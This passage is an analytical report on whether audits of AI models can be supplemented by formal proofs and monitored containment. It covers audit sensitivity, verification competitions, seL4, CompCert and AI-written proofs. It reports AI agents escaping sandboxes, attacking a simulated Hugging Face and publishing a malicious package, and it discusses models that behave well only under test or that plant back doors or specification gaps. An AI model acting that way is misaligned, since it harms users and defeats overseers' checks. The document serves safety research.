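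Mythos 5 also tried to escape its sandbox in 59% of runs on tasks such as ordinary software engineering, so a general test of how models respond to impossible tasks could have given auditors a warning even if they had not thought of hacking.

Anthropic has made these scenarios a standard part of its pre-release testing, along with a simplified version of the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. None of the eight models in the table attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked it in 38% of runs, which shows that the test can detect a model that would attack. The tests have continued with later models. Zvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the system card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on whether the model will publish harmful content to public software registries.

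New tests now cover the flaws that the old ones missed. However, Anthropic wrote them after the event, and detecting the last flaw is little evidence that tests will detect the next one. Results can also depend heavily on the scenario. Anthropic replayed the incidents with different models, starting just before a harmful action. Opus 5 declined to take the harmful action every time in the Mythos 5 incident, but took it nearly every time in the research model's incident. A laboratory that had tested only the first incident would have thought the problem was solved.

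This problem is worse because developers don't know the root cause, which would let them work out where else to expect the behaviour. A better score on the new tests may therefore mean only that training has suppressed the behaviour in situations resembling those tests.

Anthropic says that building evaluations that reliably reveal every failure before release is an unsolved problem. But that is not enough to establish the third premise, because a laboratory can accept some misses. For the laboratory that starts at 10% and has a limit of 1%, the premise is true only if no amount of effort can bring audits to the 91% sensitivity the laboratory needs.

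### Misses that would support the third premise

Showing that audits have reached their limit would take evidence that they stop improving even after auditors learn from their misses, which a single miss cannot provide. Suppose audits now miss 40% of dangerous flaws. If each round of improvements halves that share, it falls to 5% after three rounds, low enough for a clean audit to satisfy the laboratory with a 1% limit. If the share stays at 40% despite the same effort, a clean audit never lowers the probability of a dangerous goal below about 4.5%.

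The kinds of misses would matter as well as their number. It would be a bad sign if models passed tests for a flaw and then showed it in real use, especially if making the tests more realistic did not help. It would be worse if several independent teams using different methods all missed the same flaws, since combining their audits would then add little. The most worrying misses would be ones where auditors knew what the model had done and still could not build a test that reproduced it. With Mythos 5, by contrast, Anthropic reproduced the behaviour easily.

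Laboratories can test how well audits work without waiting for incidents. For each new generation of models, a separate team could plant 20 new flaws of kinds the auditors had not seen, and mix the flawed models with sound ones. An audit with 91% sensitivity would miss about two of the 20 flaws, and one with 60% sensitivity would miss about eight. If the true sensitivity were 91%, an audit would miss eight or more flaws in only about one in 5,000 trials. One trial could distinguish a good audit from a poor one on planted flaws, and a series of trials over several generations would show whether the audits were improving.

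Natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, so laboratories would also need to trace each real incident back to the audit that preceded it. They should check whether the model had passed a relevant test, whether the records contained unread evidence of the flaw, and whether auditors could reproduce the behaviour afterwards. In the four incidents at Anthropic, the flaws appear to have been missed mostly because tests didn't cover them or nobody read the evidence. More or better auditing can reduce both problems.

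### Whether there is anything to switch to

The fourth premise depends on whether proofs would cover the tasks on which audits fail, and the incidents cannot show whether they would. Laboratories also could not replace testing with an alternative until that alternative was ready. Until then, the argument supports, at most, spending additional money on something other than more audits of the same kind.

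Dropping the audits would increase risk even if they are as flawed as the incidents suggest. An audit with 57% sensitivity would still stop 57 of every 100 models with a dangerous goal. Without it, a developer with no other safeguard would release all 100.

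## What a safety proof would cover if testing failed

When a laboratory's audits can no longer reach the sensitivity it needs, money spent on guaranteed safe AI will help only if proofs still work. The value of that spending therefore depends on the probability that proofs work given that testing has failed, which may be much lower than the probability that they work at all. If engineers could prove things only about systems that are also easy to test, shifting effort to proofs would add evidence only about systems the laboratory could already test well.

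How much a safety proof covers depends on what it is about. Engineers can try to prove properties of a neural network, of a program or design it produces, or of a whole system that includes the network, a monitor and a backup that can take over.

### Proofs about the neural network

Tools for proving properties of neural networks compete every year. Each problem consists of a network and a claim about it, for example that changing the pixel values of a certain photograph by up to 1/255 each never changes the label the network gives it. The tool must prove the claim or find an input for which it is false within a time limit.

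The leading tools start from the range of allowed inputs and calculate, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit of the network could take. If nothing in the final range would change the label, the claim holds for every allowed input, including those nobody has tried. However, the calculated ranges are often too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, a tool that treats the two terms of x − x as unrelated will place the answer between −1 and 1. Splitting the problem into x below 0.5 and x above it narrows each answer to between −0.5 and 0.5. Each split adds computation, and large networks can need a great many splits.

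*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives the best result of any tool on five sets of problems.

| Task of the network | Parameters | Numbers in the input | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
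| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning aircraft of collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Scheduling power on a grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Running databases and video streams | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Sorting photographs into 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 39 | 22 |

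A network with millions of parameters can be verified if it has few inputs and the claim is narrow. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, far fewer than a leading language model. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are especially hard to verify. The winning team contributed a problem set of image-classifying transformers, which it cut down to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters because larger ones were too difficult.

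The sentence classifiers come closest to processing language, but a separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proofs cover only what the classifiers do with those numbers. Even so, tools found counterexamples to 61% of the claims.

Training a network so that tools can prove things about it can also make it less accurate. One such image classifier labelled 57% of test images correctly, and the winning tool could prove for only 35% that the label would stay correct if pixel values changed by up to 8/255. For a similar network and changes of up to 2/255, the corresponding figures were 84% and 66%.

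For a language model, a safety claim would have to cover every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier with access only to the model's answers might have to try them all, unless the prompts follow a fixed structure such as a grammar. Tools that analyze a network's internals avoid this, but they only work on much smaller networks. Nobody knows how to write "this model is not scheming" as a condition on inputs and outputs.

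In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes extracting a program from a neural network and proving properties of the program instead of the network. His team trained a network to add numbers, used an automated tool to turn what it had learned into Python code, and proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example. It is much less clear that anyone could extract a readable program from a model that gives research advice.

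The verification tools also make mistakes. The organisers marked one answer from the winning tool as incorrect, and 94 from the tool in fourth place. The competition does not yet require proofs that an independent program can check, although the organisers name this as a long-term goal.

### Proofs about what the network produces

When an AI system writes a program, engineers can ignore the network and ask for a proof about the program. A small checker then examines every step of the proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which introduced the approach, notes that people can write such a checker in a few hundred lines of code. Nobody has to trust the system that wrote the program or the proof, because a false proof fails the check.

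The best reason to expect proofs to work where audits fail is that even a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test cannot get a faulty program past the proof checker if the specification rules out the fault.

Real software has reached this standard. In *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's 2026 programme statement, Ammann cites seL4, an operating-system kernel of roughly 10,000 lines. In a project run by DARPA, the US military research agency, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But AI systems now write programs larger than seL4 without a proof. In one test Ammann cites, Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own.

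The specification is easiest to write when an older program already does the job. Dalrymple and colleagues propose having AI translate software from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, with a proof that the new program behaves the same as the old one. In 2024 this was possible only for some simple kinds of program. A plan or a physical design is harder. Whether it works also depends on the world, so the proof needs a world model too.

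### Proofs about a monitored controller

As in the grid example, engineers can also leave the network unverified and prove something about the system around it. Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller whose combined behaviour the proof covers. The argument needs a set of states S with two properties:

1. Every state in S is acceptable under the specification.
2. From any state in S, the backup's next action leads to another state in S.

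The monitor allows an action only if the world model predicts that the action will keep the system in S. Otherwise the backup acts. If the world model is right, a system that starts in S never leaves it, however badly the main controller behaves.

In one problem set from the 2026 competition, tools had to check conditions of this kind over every state within fixed bounds. The set had 12 networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, each combining a controller with a model of the system it controls, and their states had only two to six variables. The best tools reached an answer for all 12 networks, finding that six met the conditions and six did not.

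Another set of claims concerned the stability of a small drone. The best tools proved 68 of them and refuted the other 12. A small neural network trained to imitate a drone's motion stood in for the drone, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate.

The backup also needs a safe state to put the system into. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off a self-driving car's controller in traffic would be dangerous, so the backup has to bring the car to a stop. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down unless someone verifies it again, so that each proof has to cover less time. For many office tasks, however, no backup can undo an action. Once an agent has published a malicious software package, as Claude Mythos 5 did, other computers may install it before anyone can intervene.

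### When the world model is wrong

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is the fullest critique of the approach. He argues that proofs apply to symbols and that no engineered system comes with a proof of how it will behave physically. He reasons that if such proofs were practical, people would already have produced some for their commercial value.

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

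Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The earlier standby power example has 8,760 hourly steps in a year. If the model is wrong in one hour in 100,000, the bound is only about 92%. To stay within the limit of one blackout in 1,000 years, the operator would have to know that the model is wrong in no more than about one hour in 9 million, or once in 1,000 years. This bound is cautious, because most model errors would not cause a blackout. But the operator could establish such a low error rate only from records far longer than anyone has, the same difficulty that made testing alone inadequate.

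They also argue that an AI system that can reliably carry out dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so accurate world models must be possible. That doesn't mean people could audit such a model.

An attacker also needs only one plan that works, whereas a proof must cover every plan the system might follow. The better reply from proponents of guaranteed safe AI is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them.

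People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the things a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This works for a self-driving car, because a pedestrian can step into the road at any moment but only at a limited speed. It does not work for a chatbot, because a user who might do anything with an answer could use almost any answer to cause harm.

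In biology, the difficulty of a safety proof depends on how much it claims. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares the requirement to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that Dickson was criticizing the wrong proposal, since Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a much simpler machine that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens.

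The commenter is right about that machine, which needs to do little more than compare sequences with a list. But this check would miss any pathogen not on the list, and Dalrymple and colleagues also hope for a system that bounds the risk of any sequence. Dickson's objection applies fully to that broader goal.

### When the specification leaves out the harm

Even with a valid proof and an accurate world model, a system can still do harm that its specification does not mention. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. The rule could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes to be harmful, but engineers would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

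Engineers can use a measurable substitute for harmlessness, such as the absence of certain words or topics. But a capable system that optimises against the substitute will tend to find cases where the two differ. Dickson gives the example of misinformation, where a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer two useful replies. First, engineers can sometimes specify safety for a whole system when they cannot do so for its parts. Nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but "the car does not hit anything" is much easier to state. Second, engineers can choose a rule that is stricter than necessary, such as forbidding a system any contact with the outside world, though this may also prevent much of its useful work.

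Someone must also confirm that the proof describes the system in use. Dickson points out that the user of an online chatbot cannot tell whether the model answering them is the one in the proof. Ammann lists this among the problems her programme still has to solve.

### A firewall and a research assistant

A firewall decides which packets of data may enter or leave a network. Its specification might require that no packet leaves unless its source, destination and type are on an approved list. The world model is small, consisting of the packet format and how the processor carries out instructions.

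Testing cannot cover every packet a firewall might receive. The addresses, port numbers and protocol in a common type of packet take up 104 bits, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ combinations. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take over 600 trillion years. An AI system that wrote the firewall could hide a back door that opens for just one combination, and an audit would almost certainly miss it. A proof would have to cover that combination too, so the proof checker would reject the program.

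Dickson's objections partly hold even here. Attackers have broken into verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, and even a perfect firewall cannot block traffic through a second connection that an engineer has left open. A proof would have prevented the set-up error behind the four incidents at Anthropic only if it had covered the configuration in use. The firewall also cannot detect whether an approved message is harmful. Within these limits, the supporters of proof are right, and a proof gives a much stronger guarantee than an audit could.

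An AI assistant might design alignment experiments, run them and advise a laboratory on whether its next model is safe. Engineers could prove that the assistant's statistical code computes the stated quantity, that test data never enters training, and that the model under test cannot read the file containing the test. These proofs would rule out some of the errors that reviewers overlook.

The laboratory most wants a guarantee that the assistant's advice will not lead it to release a dangerous model. A proof would need a world model M that describes how people respond to the advice and how the next model behaves in use. But the laboratory is doing the research to find out how the next model behaves, so if it already had an M accurate enough for the proof, it would hardly need the assistant.

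Supporters can answer that a laboratory should use narrower systems instead. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an agent that works only with a theorem prover, without contact with the outside world. It could be useful for mathematics and software, but it could not interpret an experiment on a new model. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified tools but denies that they can replace work on AI safety, and he thinks that developers who gave up general AI for them could not compete. Testing is therefore weak for the research assistant, and proof offers little in its place.

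### Whether both routes fail together

Few people can write formal models and specifications, so the plan is for AI agents to do much of the work. The agents can safely search for proofs because a checker rejects any invalid one. But no checker can verify that a specification includes every important harm, or that a model includes every cause of blackouts. Writing specifications and models is therefore again a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise. An honest agent could make a mistake that people also overlook, and a scheming agent could leave a gap on purpose.

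Ammann acknowledges this dependence. She expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proof becomes easier, and says people will have to audit them carefully. She writes that how much AI can help "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are".

Some invented figures show why this matters for a funder. Suppose testing and proof each have a 30% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, proof still works in 70% of the cases where testing fails. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that AI agents make errors of judgement that people cannot detect, and that this ruins both approaches. Otherwise each fails independently with a probability of 12.5%, so that each still fails 30% of the time overall. The chance that both fail is then

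0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² ≈ 0.21,

and proof works in only about 29% of the cases where testing fails. The same proof technology is worth less than half as much as a replacement for testing, although its overall reliability has not changed.

People can weaken the link by writing the important specifications themselves. If the shared cause then made proof fail only half the time, proof would work in about 63% of the cases where testing fails. People could realistically write a firewall's specification, which may fit on a page, but not the specification for a model of a national economy.

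Auditing a specification also has an advantage over auditing a model, because the text stays the same whether or not anyone is testing it, and reviewers can take months over it. Laboratories could measure how well these audits work by deliberately leaving things out of a specification and checking whether reviewers notice. Once the system is running, a monitor can compare the world model's predictions with what happens. This gives evidence that does not depend on the judgement of the agents that wrote the world model, but it will not reveal a harm that nobody thought to measure.

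### Which failures of testing a proof could repair

The table applies these limits to the ways in which testing has failed or might fail.

| Failure of testing | What a proof could do |
| --- | --- |
| An audit never triggers a rare fault | Rule the fault out in a program or small controller, but not yet in a large language model |
| A model behaves well only when it recognises a test | Block forbidden programs and actions in tests and in use alike, without revealing the model's aims |
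| A test environment has a route to real systems | Close the route, if the proof covers the actual hardware and configuration |
| Nobody reads the evidence of a fault | Reject faulty work automatically, if the specification names the fault |
| Several studies share a false assumption | Make the assumption explicit, without showing that it is false |
| Reviewers misjudge what an experiment reveals | Very little |
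| Nobody has thought of the harm | Nothing, unless a broader restriction happens to prevent it |

Proofs could therefore help most with limiting what an untrustworthy system can reach and securing the software around it, and least with the overall safety assessment, where a hidden stall would cause harm. A laboratory that can no longer trust its audits would have good reason to pay for verified containment, but would still need another way to find out whether its next model is aligned.

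## How long verified systems have taken to build

Lead time is the time from the decision to build a safety tool to the day people can rely on it. If verified containment has a lead time of ten years and a laboratory starts on it only when its audits stop working, the laboratory will spend ten years without either safeguard. Engineers have finished only a handful of substantial verified systems, and the histories of those systems are the best evidence of how long the work takes when people do it largely by hand.

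### The stages of lead time

A verified system needs seven kinds of work:

1. Theory: finding a mathematical language that can express the system and the claims about it.
2. Tools: writing the software and libraries that people use to build and check proofs.
3. Specification: stating what the system should do and, for guaranteed safe AI, modelling the world it acts in.
4. Training: teaching enough people to do the work.
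5. Proof: showing that the system meets the specification.
6. Integration: fitting the verified part into a product that does a job.
7. Acceptance: persuading users and regulators to depend on it.

Theory has to come first, because nobody can write tools or specifications in a language that doesn't exist yet. Toolmaking, specification and training can then go on side by side. The main proof needs all three, and integration and acceptance come after it. If nobody starts a stage before the work it depends on is complete, the lead time in years is

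L = theory + max(tools, specification, training) + proof + integration + acceptance.

Suppose the tools take two years, the specification three and the training four. Hiring more toolmakers would not shorten the lead time, because the proof still could not start until the training was finished. Trained people have been scarce in practice. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) cites a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods, and the most demanding methods still required PhD-level expertise a decade later.

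In practice the stages overlap. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware. As Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe in *seL4*, one team designed a first version with limited functions while another built the libraries for the proof. The proof team then wrote the specification and began proofs about it while the developers finished the design and the C code. Trying to prove something about a specification also exposes mistakes in it. The first part of the seL4 proof led to about 500 changes in the project's two specifications, roughly half of them to correct bugs.

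### Four verified systems

The table compares seL4 with three other cases. CompCert is a compiler that translates C source code into machine code. Its proof shows that the machine code behaves as the source code specifies. HACMS, the DARPA programme that tested seL4 on a helicopter, aimed to make vehicles resistant to hacking. HMAC with SHA-256 is a method for checking that nobody has altered a message. The proof is for the version in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. A dash means Fisher and colleagues give no figure.

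| System | Start | Main proof | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Person-years | From main proof to serious use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| seL4 | About 2005 | 2009 | 8,700 | 200,000 | 25 | At most 7 years, to helicopter test flights |
| CompCert | About 2004 | By 2009 | 5,900 | 32,000 | 3 | 6 years to commercial sale, 9 to reported use in nuclear power |
| HACMS vehicles | By early 2013 | 16 months after the start | 80,000 | – | – | Under 2 years, to helicopter test flights |
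| HMAC with SHA-256 in OpenSSL | – | 2015 | 407 | 14,400 | – | None, because the code came before the proof |

Some of the dates are inferences. The start date for seL4 is the year three of its developers published a call to verify operating systems. HACMS had three phases of 18 months each and had held its final demonstration by September 2017, so it must have begun by early 2013 and finished its second phase by early 2016.

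The person-year figures for seL4 come from Trustworthy Systems, the group that built it, and include design, documentation and research. Klein and colleagues attribute about 20 person-years to the proof, nine of which went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. They estimate that a second kernel of the same kind would take eight person-years in all.

Leroy reports in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009) that he and his collaborators had worked on the CompCert compiler for five years. They wrote all 42,000 lines of the project for a proof assistant, a program that helps people construct proofs and checks each step. About 14% of the lines are the compiler itself, 10% define the languages involved, and 76% are proof.

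The cryptographic proof covers 407 lines of code, a very small part of OpenSSL. In 2014, researchers found Heartbleed, a flaw in another part of the library that let attackers steal secret keys. The proof could not have prevented it.

HACMS was the fastest of the large projects, partly because its engineers set out to prove less. Within 16 months they had rewritten much of a small drone's software in a language that rules out common memory errors. They had also proved that the drone ignores malformed messages and those from unauthorised senders, and eventually acts on valid ones. These guarantees are useful but much weaker than the proof that seL4 always follows its specification.

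The programme also began with several of the stages already complete. According to Fisher and colleagues, the existence of seL4 and CompCert was crucial to DARPA's decision to fund it. In the second phase, the engineers used seL4 to separate the flight-critical software from ordinary, unverified programs. They flew the modified helicopter 18 months ahead of schedule, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in its handling. With verified parts available, engineers could protect a complicated vehicle in about three years, although the total was up to 11 years counting from the start of work on seL4.

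### From a finished proof to a trusted product

CompCert has the best-documented path into use. Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues, a group that included Airbus engineers, were evaluating it for flight-control software by about 2012. It went on sale in 2015. *CompCert* (2018), by Kästner, Barrho and colleagues, describes how MTU, a German manufacturer, used the compiler for software that controls emergency diesel generators at nuclear power stations.

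Aviation took much longer, about 17 years from the main proof. In early 2026, AbsInt, which markets CompCert, announced that the compiler had qualified for use with a computer on ATR 42 and ATR 72 aircraft. The announcement, published by Aerospace Innovations as *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), describes this as the first time that developers of critical avionics software could claim certification credit for using a compiler. The credit lets them replace some tests of the machine code with checks on the source code.

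The proof kept growing during those years. In *Verifying a compiler*, Leroy (2011) put the project at 50,000 lines and four person-years. By 2018 it had reached 100,000 lines and six person-years, as the developers added support for more processors and more of the C language. A product that customers want to buy can need more than twice as much proof as the first research version.

MTU also had to do a good deal of checking itself, because the proof did not cover every step between the source code and the running program. It tested the program that prepares source files for CompCert, and used a separate tool to compare the final machine code with CompCert's output. It used another tool to search the source code for errors such as division by zero, which the proof does not protect against. MTU had previously switched off its compiler's optimisations as a precaution. With CompCert it could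 use them, and the estimated worst-case processor load fell by about 28%.

A determined customer could probably have shortened the wait. Aviation regulators are unusually cautious. A laboratory protecting its own servers may not need outside approval, but it would still have to do the kind of checking that MTU did.

### Why proofs grow faster than systems

Ammann writes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system. The main reason is that different parts can interfere with each other. An invariant is a fact that must remain true whatever the system does, for example that a stored memory address always leads to a valid object. Proving more than 150 invariants took the seL4 team about 80% of the effort in the first part of the proof.

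In the worst case, the team must show that every operation preserves every invariant. A system with 20 operations and 50 invariants then needs 1,000 separate arguments. If both numbers double, it needs 4,000.

Good design can keep the growth closer to proportional. CompCert translates a program in a series of steps, each with its own specification and proof of 1,500 to 3,000 lines, so adding a step adds roughly one more proof of that size. A kernel is much harder to divide up because its parts depend heavily on each other. Fisher and colleagues suggest this as one reason seL4 took so much more work than CompCert. Their other reason is that correctness is harder to define for a kernel, which needs a long description, than for a compiler, whose output only has to do what the source program does.

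Concurrency, in which several programs run at once and affect each other, makes proofs harder still. Two programs of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and two of 20 steps each in about 138 billion. A proof has to hold for every order, though it need not list them all. The seL4 team limited this problem by verifying the kernel for a single processor and allowing interruptions only at a few chosen points, but a laboratory can't run a large AI system under those restrictions.

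The finished systems do not give an exact rate of growth. CompCert has about five lines of proof for each line of the compiler, seL4 had 23 in 2009, and the OpenSSL code has 35. RockSalt, which checks whether code is safe to run in a web browser, is only about 100 lines long but has 100 lines of proof for each line of code. The smallest program has the highest ratio because the teams proved different things about different kinds of software.

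Proofs also grow when people want stronger guarantees about the same system. By 2017, the seL4 proof had reached 480,000 lines, although the kernel had grown only to about 10,000 lines. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes some of the additions, including proofs that the kernel enforces access rights and that its machine code matches the C code.

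### What a change costs

The work needed to change a verified system depends on what the change affects. The seL4 team added a system call (a service that programs can request from the kernel) that combined several existing ones. Designing and writing it took a day, and updating the proof took less than a week of one person's time.

Larger changes took far more work. Adding interrupts and fuller memory management made the kernel's prototype 37% larger and altered another 12% of it. Development took several person-months, but the proof took another one and a half to two person-years, or about 32% of all the verification effort until then, which is roughly in proportion to the size of the change.

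A later change affected less than 5% of the code but took about one person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. It introduced a temporary permission to reply to a message. The kernel then had to create and delete permissions in the middle of other operations, which broke assumptions in the rest of the proof. Verification does save some maintenance, because developers no longer have to fix coding errors in the verified part.

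AI companies change their systems often. Suppose a safety proof took 11 person-years, as the part specific to seL4 did, and updating it for each new model took 17% of that effort. A company with a new model every four months would need about 5.6 person-years of proof work every year, or a permanent team of about six people.

The company can avoid most of this work by leaving the neural network outside the proof and verifying a small monitor, which may not need to change when the network does. It would still have to update the world model as the world changed. For example, a proof about an electricity grid might need revising whenever a new power station opened.

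### How far guaranteed safe AI resembles these systems

The verified systems give a fair idea of how long it takes to build a secure kernel or a monitor for a simple machine. They are a weaker guide to how long it would take to build systems that depend on models of power grids, economies or people.

The main specification for seL4 took about four person-months, less than 2% of the total effort. The team could decide what the kernel should do and write it down, whereas people modelling a grid or a population have to find out how it behaves.

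Modeling was difficult even for CompCert, which models only programming languages and processors. Leroy thought the formal definitions of the languages were perhaps the most delicate thing users had to trust. The programming-language researcher John Regehr later tested several compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs. The few in CompCert were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. Processors come with detailed manuals, and their makers want them to behave predictably, so they should be much easier to model than an economy.

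For some of the systems that guaranteed safe AI is meant to cover, the theory is also unfinished. Ammann's programme, which runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, is developing theory and tools at the same time. In May 2026 it was still working out a common language for the models. It is hard to tell from the record how long such work takes. Researchers published the first proof of a compiler in 1967 and had a machine check one in 1972, more than 30 years before work on CompCert began, and a lead time counted from the start of CompCert leaves out those decades.

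### Projects that never finished

The four cases in the table are also all successes, so they overstate the chance that a newly funded project will succeed. Klein and colleagues list earlier operating-system verification projects that stopped well short of a full proof. A project at UCLA in the 1970s completed 90% of its specification and 20% of its proofs after five person-years. The Provably Secure Operating System, from the same period, never completed any substantial proofs about its code. Two later projects, VFiasco and Robin, produced a precise model of much of the programming language C++ but did not verify a substantial part of a kernel.

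Suppose ten projects begin, three finish after five years each, and seven never finish. Anyone who studies only the finished systems will conclude that the lead time is five years. But a funder who backed one of the ten at random would have had a 30% chance of getting a system.

Teams also choose problems they expect they can solve. The seL4 team kept the system small and designed it with the proof in mind. Fisher and colleagues advise against trying to verify existing code. A laboratory that wants guarantees about a large system it already runs would start from a worse position.

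Past build times may also overstate how long future projects will take. The seL4 and CompCert teams were small and had to invent many of their methods, which later teams can reuse. At an assumed £150,000 per person-year, all the work on seL4 up to 2009 would cost less than £4 million. A large AI company could afford many such projects at once, which would improve the chance that at least one succeeded. Money would do less to shorten stages that must be done in sequence.

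### A range of lead times without help from AI

The table turns this record into rough lead times, counted from the decision to build until the first serious use.

| Type of system | Lead time | Basis for the lower figure | Basis for the upper figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Containment built from existing verified parts | 3–5 years | Two phases of HACMS | All three phases of HACMS |
| A new verified component with a clear specification | 5–14 years | A second seL4-like kernel, then two phases of HACMS | CompCert, from its start to reported use in nuclear power |
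| A system that needs a new kind of world model | 9–18 years | The figure above plus 3.5 years | The figure above plus 3.5 years |

The lower figure for a new component assumes that four people could do the eight person-years of work on a second kernel in two years. The extra 3.5 years for a new kind of world model is the length of Ammann's programme. The last row, counted from the programme's start in mid-2024, gives a date between about 2033 and 2042.

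All these ranges assume that people do the proofs without help from AI, that the project succeeds and keeps its funding, and that the verified part is no larger than a kernel or a compiler. They also assume a customer willing to be among the first users. Approval for use in aircraft would raise the upper end of the range for a new component from 14 years to about 22.

The range for containment is the most reliable, because engineers have already built such systems in about that time. The range for new world models depends on a research programme finishing its theory and tools on schedule. Each year the theory is late would add about a year to the lead time, and the history of compilers shows that such delays can last decades.

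## How far AI shortens the work of verification

The lead times of three to 18 years are based on people writing the proofs, but AI systems can now write many of them. Proof took most of the effort on seL4, so this could make verified systems available much sooner, but only if the other stages also take less time.

### From competition problems to research mathematics

The best evidence that AI can write difficult proofs comes from mathematics, where people usually agree on the statement they want proved. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that works in Lean. Lean is a proof assistant in which the user builds a proof from commands called tactics. At each step, AlphaProof receives the facts established so far and the goals that remain. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates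 how hard the rest of the proof will be, a search program tries the suggestions, and Lean returns the result of each one. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains on many variants of the problem before returning to the original.

Few problems had been written in Lean, so the team used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove them. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a separate geometry system, it earned a silver medallist's score, but it needed days of computing.

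The translations did not have to be accurate, because a mistranslated problem is still useful practice. But a safety proof is of little use if its formal statement doesn't match what people meant by "safe".

Other systems have since improved quickly. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that leading systems now prove over 90% of miniF2F, a standard set of olympiad-level problems. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten open research problems, all found by an early version of its Astra model. The model then wrote a Lean proof of each result. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000, but that figure excludes formalisation (translating an argument into a language that a machine can check), so it doesn't show how cheap formalisation has become.

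In a later and much larger release on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model that it had given roughly 4,000 problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

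Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of OpenAI's results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is mainly worried about the majority that Lean has not checked. That majority also suggests that formalisation still takes work. If it took almost none, OpenAI would presumably have formalised the remaining 58% before publishing.

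### Verified programs

Verified software is closer to what guaranteed safe AI needs. Several benchmarks use Dafny, a language in which the programmer writes conditions alongside the code and an automatic solver tries to prove that the code meets them. Verus does the same for programs in Rust. In Lean, the programmer has to write more of the proof.

DafnyBench contains 782 programs that already have specifications, and an AI system must add the hints that the solver needs. The first published score, from Claude 3 Opus, was 68%. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro that reached 92.7%. In a harder benchmark, vericoding, the system gets only a specification and must write both the code and the proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives vericoding's release scores, which count a problem as solved if any tested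 model solved it.

One VeriContest test covers the whole job, from a problem description to verified Rust code. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) ran their own system on 687 VeriContest problems.

| Benchmark | What the AI system has to do | First published score | Later score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
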